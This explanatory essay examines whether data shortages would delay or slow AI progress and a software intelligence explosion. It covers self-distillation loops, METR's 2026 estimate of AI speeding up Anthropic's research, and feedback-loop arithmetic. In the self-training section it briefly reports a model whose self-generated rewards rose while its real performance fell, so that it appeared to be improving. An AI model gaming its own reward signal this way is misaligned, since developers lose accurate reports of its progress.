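The pattern reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling much faster but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own showed a matching change in trend. METR's index comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assesses public models on tasks relevant to AI research. In a note on 5 December, METR's researchers suggested that capability depends on both how well a model predicts and how well it uses extra output tokens, such as reasoning tokens. As Techkoll explains, benchmark scores can rise through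 better use of output tokens while loss hardly changes, and the balance between prediction and token use has shifted over time at OpenAI.

This could make the indices rise steadily even though neither ability improved steadily. From 2024 to 2025, most of the gain would have come from better use of tokens, and in 2026 more of it would have come from better prediction. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. Testing it would require measuring how each model's score changes with its token limit. If the hypothesis is right, capability gains could slow after a data shortage even if reinforcement learning kept working, because one of the two sources of improvement would have weakened.

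### Measurements that could settle the question

The published curves plot loss against time, but a direct test of a data limit would plot it against the number of unique human-written tokens each model had read. If loss kept falling while that number stayed fixed, developers could improve pretraining without more human text. If loss fell only when the number rose, progress in 2026 would still depend on a supply that grows slowly.

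A reader would also need to know the number of passes over the text, the amount of synthetic data and the compute used to interpret such a plot. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help separate better methods from larger runs. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token would remove much of the problem with tokenizers. Separate results for code, scientific papers and ordinary prose would show whether a shortage was beginning in one kind of text while loss on the others was still improving.

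## Making training data better than the best human work

Patel and Han's experiments suggest that much of the progress in pretraining came from better data. So far, developers have improved their data mainly by finding, cleaning up or commissioning good human work. Once models do better work than any person, developers will have no better human work to collect.

### The human-quality ceiling

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson calls this limit the human-quality ceiling, which is roughly the quality of the best training data that developers can easily get from human experts or their existing work. A skilled undergraduate's worked solution is below the ceiling, and a demonstration by a superintelligent system would be above it.

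Filtering removes pages that fall far short of the best human work, and rewriting good pages produces more text close to that level. Paid experts supply demonstrations at about that level. An environment in which a model has to rebuild a complex program also depends on the skill of the engineers who wrote the original. To surpass the best human work, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any they learned from, which takes a lot of thinking and therefore scarce computing power.

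The ceiling is not precisely defined. In a footnote in Forethought's newsletter version, simple adaptations of human work count as human data, but very elaborate ones do not. People can also set tasks that they cannot solve but whose answers they can check, and a model's solution to such a task is above the ceiling. Davidson therefore expects data to keep improving beyond the ceiling, but with more difficulty. He adds that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling, so if progress there has not slowed, the ceiling's effect is probably small. In mathematics, models have passed the ceiling without an obvious slowdown, but proofs are unusually easy to check.

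### Chess models that beat their examples

A model can perform better than the examples it learns from. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked whether a model that learns by predicting what people would do must stop at human level. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated below a set limit. The training data contained only the written moves, not the rules of chess.

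Exact imitation would not be enough. If a model picks each move with the same probability as the players it learned from, it plays like a player chosen at random for each move, and its average result can't beat the best player's. The gain comes from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature τ, a move with probability p gets a new probability proportional to

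p^(1/τ)

Suppose that players find the good move in a position 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make one of six different mistakes, each 10 per cent of the time. The model also finds the good move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1, but 73 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5 and 98 per cent at 0.25. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, which the good move wins because the mistakes are split six ways.

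At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games between players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent scores about 95 per cent against them. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions where the players often blundered.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player who does so. Better players also varied less in their moves, so a vote could correct less. The researchers say their result shows that errors were removed and is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

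### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outperform its sources, one of which is voting. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then trained models on text from simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts.

In the first test, each expert knew 20 per cent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, because the experts' mistakes were all different. When most people share the same misconception, the most common answer is wrong. A model can still do well in that case if people write mostly about what they know, because most writing about law, for example, then comes from lawyers. When each expert knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts, models trained on enough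 of these specialists answered almost perfectly.

The hardest test required combining two facts that no single expert knew together. For example, one expert may know who wrote a song and another where that songwriter was born. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts but correctly answered only 34 per cent of the questions that combined them, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60 per cent right.

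A model that copies people can therefore become better than the best person, but it may still be limited to what people collectively know and what follows from combining that knowledge. Abreu and colleagues say their three categories leave out the discovery of new skills, which is what a self-improving AI would need most.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, wanted a way to train AI on tasks whose results people cannot judge directly. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017), he proposed extending AlphaGo Zero's training loop to other kinds of work. In that loop, tree search finds better moves than the network does alone.

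In the amplification step, a model thinks for longer or runs as many copies to give a better answer than it could give immediately. In the distillation step, the model trains to give that better answer directly. The improved model then begins the next round. The method is now known by the title of a later summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person coordinates the copies. The person splits a question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. The model then trains on the original question and the final answer. At first the copies are no help, so the model learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the range of questions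 it can answer grows with each round.

In one experiment, a model learned to predict where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. To find the item's place after 32 shuffles, the system has the model predict its place after 16, then predict where an item starting there would be after another 16. A model that has learned 16 shuffles can therefore produce training examples for 32 without anyone supplying the answers.

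The models learned this and four similar tasks almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a simple program, rather than a person, split the questions, and all five tasks divide neatly into parts, so the experiments did not show whether people can divide real problems this way.

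### Where the cycle can fail

Amplification fails if many copies do no better than one. Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies need not be efficient, since even a 10 per cent improvement gives the model something to learn. But mistakes can accumulate. If a task takes 32 shuffles, each is right 99 per cent of the time, and nothing catches the errors, all 32 are right only 72 per cent of the time. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them removes fewer errors than a vote among different people.

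Judging the result is even harder. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, when the real outcome won't be known for about ten years. Copies of the model could separately estimate costs, passenger numbers and risks, and a person could weigh the answers. But the person might be able to judge each part and still miss a problem that appears only when the parts interact. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* noted that amplification also lacks the outside check that AlphaGo Zero had in the results of finished games.

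Distillation may also lose part of the improvement. AlphaGo Zero's network was far weaker without search, even after training on millions of games to match the search's output. A model trained to answer immediately may similarly learn to guess answers it used to work out.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that he could not see any concrete setup in which all the parts worked together. It seemed to him that Christiano's answers to some objections made others worse. Christiano himself, in *Capability amplification* (2019), judged this step less tractable than the other problems in his research plan.

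### Models that learn from their own reasoning

Researchers have since tried similar cycles with language models. Of those covered here, *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. Its method extends on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees the correct solution and guides the model's own attempt. After each update, the improved model replaces the copy, so better reasoning in one round leads to better guidance in the next. The model also shortens its long solutions and trains on the shortened versions that reach the right answer.

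They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can either answer directly or think at length first. The table shows average scores on four mathematics competitions:

| Parameters | Direct mode before training | Direct mode after training | Original model's thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 19.5% | 66.0% | 62.1% |
| 4 billion | 17.6% | 61.9% | 60.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 9.2% | 26.9% | 36.9% |

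Replacing the copy made a large difference, since the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 41.0 per cent when the copy stayed fixed. But the two larger models ended up close to the level they could already reach in thinking mode, and the largest model's answers became more than four times as long. Much of the training may therefore have transferred an existing ability from one mode to the other. Gemma 4 12B, a Google model, started from a higher score and improved less, from 56.2 to 63.6 per cent. The method also relied on 14,717 problems with verified solutions.

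Other cycles have levelled off within a few rounds. In *EvoCoT* (2025), models trained on their own explanations of known answers. One model's score rose from 63.6 to 66.7 points in two rounds and did not improve in the third, while a weaker model eventually got worse. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model learning to rewrite formal proofs made most of its gains in the first two or three rounds, perhaps because it had by then learned the most common improvements. In *Better, Faster* (2026), two older methods improved a model and then made it worse within five rounds, while a newer method kept helping but by less each time. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), a model wrote out the reasoning behind a fixed collection of texts and trained on it, and its mathematics scores rose up to the third round.

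*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains the growth and the levelling off. A model that solves 200 of 1,000 problems has 200 solutions to learn from. If training on them raises its score to 400, it has twice as many for the next round. Eventually it solves nearly all the problems within its reach, and more solutions to those teach it little. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, moving from easy problems to hard ones works better than training on a fixed mixture.

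Longer thinking has a similar limit. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), models that retried mathematics problems with feedback gained an average of 16.7 per cent on one test in the first 20 rounds and 2.2 per cent in the next 30. Training can raise this limit. In *InftyThink+* (2026), a model soon stopped benefiting from extra rounds of thought, but after reinforcement learning it kept improving into later rounds.

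Most of these experiments used small models and a fixed set of problems. AlphaZero improved for much longer because its opponent improved with it. The experiments are good evidence that a model soon learns all it can from a fixed set of problems, but weak evidence about a system that can keep finding harder problems and checking its answers.

### When the model is its own judge

When developers have no reliable way to check answers, they can reward a model for giving its own most common answer, as in R-Zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this can reinforce a wrong answer until the model almost always gives it. This happens, for example, if the model starts out giving the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time.

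If the model's most common answer is the right one, the same process makes the model reliable, but the gain is limited. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that the method will help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer. Once the model always gives the same answer, the two are equally accurate and the model can't learn anything more from the vote.

In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the votes peaked early and then fell sharply, especially on harder questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that long training with self-generated rewards failed for every model tested except one that specialised in mathematics. One model's rewards kept rising while its real performance fell, so it would have seemed to its developers to be improving.

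Wrong votes do not always cause this kind of failure. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors across a batch of problems push the model in the same direction, since unrelated errors can largely cancel out. It describes when such training works as an open question. For research that no human can judge, shared errors are the main danger, because a model's mistaken beliefs about a field would affect many of its votes in the same way.

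### New methods without a written record

Davidson's second difficulty is about a model's knowledge of its own field. He expects AI systems to match human researchers while still needing far more data than people to learn something new. They would compensate by working fast, running in large numbers, and drawing on the enormous human record of current methods, which includes tutorials, code and training environments.

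Successful research would make this record less useful. AI systems might invent a replacement for the transformer, a better programming language or a new way to organise experiments, and none of these would come with textbooks or years of forum answers. The systems could then fall below human level in methods they had invented themselves. Davidson calls the extra effort needed to make up for the missing record a "paradigm tax". He compares the situation to physics, where people today understand general relativity far better than Einstein did in 1917. A company could avoid this effort by keeping its old methods, but it would give up promising discoveries.

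AI could write its own teaching material, but Davidson thinks a few papers would not be enough for a model that learns so inefficiently. The experiment by Abreu and colleagues shows the problem on a small scale. Their model could recall almost every separate fact but often failed to combine two of them, and rewording the passages about single facts raised its score only from 34 to 37 per cent. Similarly, a model that has read one paper on a new method might be able to describe the method but not use it in a new design. Writing out the reasoning helped much more than rewording, so models could partly compensate by thinking longer.

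Writing the examples would take little compute. A model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters for each token, could write a million documents of 2,000 tokens with about 2 × 10^20 operations. If each document also reported a new experiment that trained a 100-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 1 per cent of a training run of 10^26 operations. Making the examples correct and varied enough would be harder.

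Davidson thinks companies can reduce the tax by improving data efficiency. A reader commenting on the Forethought essay suggests that AI may need to learn about as efficiently as people before an intelligence explosion can begin, because good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field. If so, the difficulty would delay the start of the explosion rather than slow its early stages.

Human researchers face a version of this problem too, since nobody has ten years' experience with a method invented last month. Davidson credits Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, with the point that AI will eventually learn new methods much better than people do. Thousands of copies of an AI could read everything about an invention and practise with it at the same time. However, Davidson expects AI training to become as data-efficient as human learning only late in a software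 intelligence explosion.

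## Whether a data limit delays, slows or stops an intelligence explosion

The effect of a data shortage on recursive improvement depends on when the shortage comes. Before AI can match human AI researchers, a shortage delays the start of recursive improvement. Once recursive improvement is under way, a shortage can make each round take longer. Later still, it can leave an AI that is excellent at AI research unable to do most other jobs.

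Davidson's essay for Forethought goes through these phases in turn. Following a suggestion from Herbie Bradley, he also separates three things that may run short. Quantity means more data of a kind that developers already have, such as more programming exercises of the same difficulty. Quality means data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard, such as better solutions to hard mathematical problems. Coverage means data on skills that the existing data doesn't teach at all, such as operating the machines in a factory. His verdicts are:

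| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching human AI researchers | Already reduces the gains from pretraining | Already reduces the gains from pretraining | Could cause a significant delay |
| Software feedback loop | Not a significant limit | Harder to improve beyond the best human work | New methods have no human record |
| Spread through the economy | Little problem once AI learns from as little data as people | No separate verdict | Companies hold the missing records, but most in competitive industries will provide them |

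### Before AI matches human researchers

Davidson takes a shortage most seriously in the first phase, because companies may have to build training tasks for most parts of AI research.

But a company doesn't have to fill every gap in its data to reach parity, the point at which its AI systems alone would make as much progress as its human researchers alone. In a footnote to the newsletter version of the Forethought essay, Davidson explains that AI systems could get through the parts of research they had little data on by constantly checking, testing and thinking for a very long time. They would be slower at those parts but make up the time through large advantages elsewhere. In practice, people would keep doing those parts. AI companies can also watch their systems attempt real AI research in-house, then write exercises for whatever goes wrong.

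AI companies also have plenty of money to generate data. Guesses reported by Transformer put data generation at around 20 per cent of their computing power, which would mean billions of dollars a year at each company. Davidson told the publication that "the market economy will find a way".

AI systems still do badly at open-ended research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a test in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. Poor data coverage would produce such a gap, but so would an inability to keep a long project on course.

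### Research speed at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, which had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

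The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

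Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors.

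The acceleration is also hard to see in released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models could fit a single jump, at a model called Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If better methods normally supply half of the growth in this product, they have to advance three times as fast to double its growth rate, or 2.5 times as fast if they normally supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast to allow for uncertainty.

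Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive for progress to go two to three times as fast. Ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that labour has to become about 10 times as productive. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12.

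This calculation leaves out data. If newly collected human data were a third input, as important as the other two, and AI did nothing to speed up its collection, labour would have to become 8 to 27 times as productive, the cube of two to three. The staff's figure of 12 is compatible with either version, so it can't show whether data is slowing Anthropic down.

METR's assessment shows that no data shortage at Anthropic in 2026 was bad enough to cancel out the help from AI. It is much weaker evidence about later shortages. AI can most easily generate and check its own practice material for well-specified tasks, and Anthropic could still draw on human experts for the rest. METR had access to measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning and saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so readers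 don't know what METR concluded about data.

Davidson's rough figures for parity are close to Cotra's for Anthropic. He expects people and AI together to supply about ten times the usual research labour at parity, which would make software progress about three times as fast and overall progress about twice as fast. This similarity doesn't mean Anthropic has reached parity, because people may still be directing the AI systems that provide the speed-up.

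### The feedback loop

The standard model of the software feedback loop depends on a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles:

software efficiency ∝ (total research effort)^r

Software efficiency here means how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. Once AI does the research, a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling also takes more work, because the easiest improvements have gone. The effort required grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so

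time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r)/2

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, the doublings get faster, which is a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

At an r of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 11 per cent less time than the last, so the pace doubles after six doublings. If the first six doublings, a 64-fold gain, take 12 months, the next six take 6 months and the six after that take 3.

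Now suppose that 30 per cent of past gains came from raising the quality of data towards that of the best human work. Once data reaches that level, this source of progress ends. If nothing replaces it, r falls to

1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84

Each doubling then takes 14 per cent more time than the last. If the first 64-fold gain still takes 12 months, the next takes about 26 months and the one after that almost five years. A loss of only one-sixth would bring r down to 1 and end the acceleration.

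This objection is much more serious than the claim that AI will run out of text. It holds if even a modest part of past progress came from a source that AI can't extend, even if there is no shortage of tokens and AI can automate research and go on improving itself.

The quantity of data matters less in this phase because, by definition, computing power stays roughly fixed. Training on a larger dataset takes more compute, so companies could not keep enlarging their datasets by large factors. Researchers can also use the same data in thousands of experiments. Davidson adds that a very fast explosion would probably require companies to use less compute for each training run, which would further reduce the need for data.

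### What past software progress consisted of

Estimates of r are based on past software progress, so they can mislead if AI systems can't continue whatever produced that progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of its speed, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months.

The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls over time, which people usually call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "a bit of a misnomer", because better data also reduces the compute needed. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) goes further and attributes a large fraction of the gains to data. It names two algorithmic changes that had very large effects in recent years, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and mid-training (an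 extra stage of training on selected data between pretraining and the final stages). Both depend on having the right datasets. Other changes, such as the Muon training algorithm, had much smaller effects than better data.

In Patel and Han's experiment, better data provided about 66 per cent of the combined gain from data and training recipes, measured in doublings. Losing all of that gain from data would lower r from 1.2 to 0.41. The experiment used small models and easy tests, but its result still makes an assumption of 30 per cent look moderate.

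Other research ties efficiency gains to scale instead. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the research group's paper, reports that most of the innovations the group tested gave small gains, adding up to less than a factor of ten. Most of the efficiency gained in pretraining over the past decade came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The transformer is the main example. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, it was about 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in runs of 10^15 operations, and about 28 times in runs of 10^17.

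The two findings conflict less than they seem to. MIT FutureTech measured efficiency by pretraining loss, whereas Patel and Han used test scores. Carefully chosen data can improve test scores more than it improves loss. A good dataset may also help most when the model is large enough to learn from it, so the same gain could depend on both data quality and model size.

Davidson accepts that dependence on scale could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. If progress would have been half as fast without growing training runs, r would be 0.6 instead of 1.2 while hardware is fixed. He counts this as a compute bottleneck because it would arise however much data there was. The classification is fair, but it means that his confidence about data isn't confidence that an explosion will happen.

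Some estimates put r below 1 even before any loss from data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, from Epoch AI's researchers, uses the inputs and outputs of an AI lab. It takes software progress to grow at a rate of 1.1, research compute at 1.3 and labour at 0.85, with compute having about two-thirds of the influence on progress. The return to research is then

r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

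This return applies when compute and labour both grow. If compute is fixed, only labour's one-third share of the influence remains, so the effective return is about 0.32. On those numbers, a data limit would make little difference to whether progress accelerates, because the lack of compute growth would already prevent acceleration.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches the opposite conclusion, based on a model in which the feedback loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. It acknowledges that fixed computing power and the months needed to train each new AI system are obstacles, but argues that there are plausible ways round them.

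The Epoch AI article proposes experiments to narrow the disagreement. Researchers could hold the data fixed while changing the algorithms, randomly assign compute budgets to teams, and test whether improvements found in small runs also work in larger ones. The first experiment would be the most relevant to the 30 per cent figure.

### A constant handicap and a growing one

Davidson answers the quality objection by arguing that running out of better human work makes every step harder by about the same proportion. The lack of a written record for new methods has a similar effect, because it applies to each new method in turn. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. A bottleneck lengthens those periods to six months and one and a half months, so the explosion takes longer but still speeds up.

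The arithmetic is right for a handicap that stays constant. Suppose that each step towards superintelligence would take half as long as the one before:

| Effect of the shortage | Length of successive steps (months) | Total for all steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | 24 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 … | 36 months |
| The first step takes 50% longer, and the handicap grows by half at each step | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 … | 72 months |
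| The first step takes 50% longer, and the handicap doubles at each step | 18, 18, 18, 18 … | No limit |
| Every step takes one month longer | 13, 7, 4, 2.5 … | No limit |

The totals assume an endless series of steps, though real progress would meet physical limits at some point. In general, let q be the ratio of each unhindered step to the one before, and let the shortage multiply the handicap by g at every step. Each actual step is then qg times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if

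qg < 1

If q is one half, the acceleration continues as long as the handicap grows by less than a factor of two per step. But if r is only slightly above 1, each step would take almost as long as the one before even without the handicap, so a slowly growing handicap is enough to stop the acceleration. When r is 1.2 and each step is a single doubling of efficiency, q is 0.89, so g, the handicap's growth factor per step, must stay below 1.12 for the acceleration to continue. When r is 1.05, g must stay below about 1.03.

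The drop in r from 1.2 to 0.84 is a growing handicap in this sense. Each doubling takes 1.14 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.89 times, so g is about 1.14/0.89, or 1.28. In treating the handicap as constant, Davidson assumes that data keeps improving but takes more resources to improve, while the 30 per cent calculation assumes that it stops improving.

The truth could easily lie between them. Of the original 1.2 doublings per doubling of effort, better data supplied 0.36. To keep the total above 1, so that progress keeps accelerating, data produced by AI would have to supply more than 0.16, or about 44 per cent of what people once gained by filtering the web and hiring experts.

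Davidson also describes a scenario in which r rises once AI passes the ceiling. If data became gradually harder to improve as it approached the best human work, that difficulty would have slowed past progress and lowered the estimates of r. It would disappear once AI had passed the ceiling and had to make its own data. He considers this scenario less likely, because extracting existing expertise seems different in kind from creating new expertise.

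The evidence favours a roughly constant handicap for work that a computer can check. Models kept improving at mathematics after passing human level, and they can find new problems, attempt them and keep the correct solutions. Better data efficiency could even shrink the handicap, since a model that learns from a few examples needs a smaller written record of each new method. Producing data also accounts for a limited share of the total cost. If that share is 20 per cent, as guessed, and compute sets the pace, generating data would have to become 3.5 times as expensive before each step took 50 per cent longer.

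The evidence on research judgement is thinner and less encouraging. The self-training loops that levelled off within a few rounds suggest that g can be well above 1 when a model works on a fixed set of problems or grades itself. Judgement may also become harder to check as AI ideas move further from what people understand. But AI research eventually produces a measurable result, so a mistaken judgement can still be corrected.

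Some delays add a fixed amount of time to each step instead of a percentage. If each step required a month of new recordings of people, or a month-long experiment that nobody could shorten, no step could take less than a month. The wait would add little to the early, slow steps but would take up most of the time in later, faster ones. Progress could accelerate at first but could not exceed twelve steps a year. That would still be very fast if each step were a large improvement.

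Davidson's estimate that a data limit will at most double the length of an explosion is therefore reasonable for research with quick and reliable tests. It is less well supported for research that needs human judgement, and it depends on r being well above 1.

### Delay while computing power grows

A data shortage that delays the start of the feedback loop can make the loop faster once it starts, because companies keep buying chips in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and its capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold. If both rates continued through a two-year delay, computing capacity would grow 6.8-fold and capacity to run agents 21-fold. The loop would then start with far more automated researchers and more computing power for their experiments.

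Suppose that an explosion starting today would take 24 months, and that research speed rises in proportion to total computing capacity. If capacity grew 6.8-fold during a two-year delay, the same work would then take about 3.5 months (24/6.8) instead of 24. The explosion would finish only about 3.5 months later than if it had started today.

This example exaggerates the effect. Research during the delay would use up some of the easier improvements, and extra chips help less when experiments have to run one after another. The growth in computing capacity may also slow. But companies would gain access to improvements that depend on larger training runs, and would have two more years to record experts and build training environments.

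A slowdown during the loop has a similar but smaller effect. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, the 24 months in the example become 36, and hardware has another year to grow, so the model with fixed computing power would overstate the total delay. If r falls below 1, growing hardware could keep progress going at a good pace, although the software loop could no longer accelerate by itself.

### How researchers interpret the 2026 evidence

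In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the loop into three stages. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. After METR published its assessment, he came to think the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index gave Anthropic a very large increase in labour.

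He changed his mind only slightly about the second link. The doubling of progress without faster growth in compute counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps. It doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. His estimate of the third link also rose a little, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from research becoming easier. He thinks the clearer lesson is that timelines are shorter. He also considers an accelerating explosion more likely than before, but far from inevitable.

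This distinction also matters for data. METR measured acceleration while computing power was growing and human experts were still contributing, whereas r applies to AI doing the research on fixed hardware. A company could double its pace with growing computing power and human help and still have an r below 1.

Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound very quickly. A simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz considers the assessment consistent with what AI companies had already said, and points out that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt's forecast is below METR's central estimate but overlaps with the low end of its range.

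Epoch AI's researchers and Kapoor and colleagues differ from these views more in emphasis than on the facts. Epoch AI's researchers treat the effects of compute and data on r as open empirical questions. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive improvement seriously and expect AI capabilities to keep rising quickly. But they think most tests of progress towards recursive improvement use tasks that are too easy to verify, and they plan to test AI agents regularly on long, messy research projects. If agents started to pass those tests, that would be strong evidence that the shortage of data on research judgement no longer mattered much. If they kept failing while their other scores rose, a lasting coverage problem would be more likely.

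### After the explosion

A software intelligence explosion would train AI mainly for AI research and related work, such as programming, mathematics and computer security. It could therefore produce a superhuman researcher that knew little about running a restaurant or a tax office. Davidson expects the AI to learn such jobs quickly, because by then it would need no more data than a person does to learn them. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

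The amount of data would then matter little. The main problem would be gaps in what the data covers, because companies may refuse to share their records. Davidson expects AI companies to reach deals for most of the data they need, but he gives an example in which owners might refuse.

Imagine three companies that supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, each making a profit of $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, their combined profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, combined profits rise to $5, but the third company takes $4 of this because it now controls the only scarce ingredient. The two that sold share the remaining $1, down from $2 before the sale. So no pair wants to sell without the third.

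An agreement among all three is also unstable. If they divide the $9 equally, each gets $3, but any one of them could get $4 by holding out. All three would do better under a binding agreement than by keeping their data, but each has a reason not to join. Davidson is unsure how realistic the example is. In industries with many similar firms, one company's data is a good substitute for another's, so one refusal matters little. Holding out makes more sense for a firm with unique records, such as the maker of an unusual machine.

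Once one firm in an industry adopts capable AI, its rivals may have to do the same or lose customers. Public services, regulated professions and monopolies face much less of this competitive pressure, which is why Davidson limits his forecast to competitive industries.

Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change, rather than capability, to decide how fast AI transforms society, even if capabilities keep improving quickly. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also ask whether computer simulations or different rules could make testing faster.

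A clinical trial is both a legal requirement and a way to collect data that doesn't exist yet. A law can change in a month, but finding out whether a drug causes harm after five years of use takes five years, unless a simulation can reliably predict the result. Building that simulation would require good data on how drugs behave in the body.

Slow adoption also slows the collection of data. A bank that lets AI handle real cases collects a record of the AI's mistakes every day, and the AI can learn from them. A hospital that keeps AI off its wards for three years collects no such record, so when it changes its policy, the AI will still have to learn how that hospital works.
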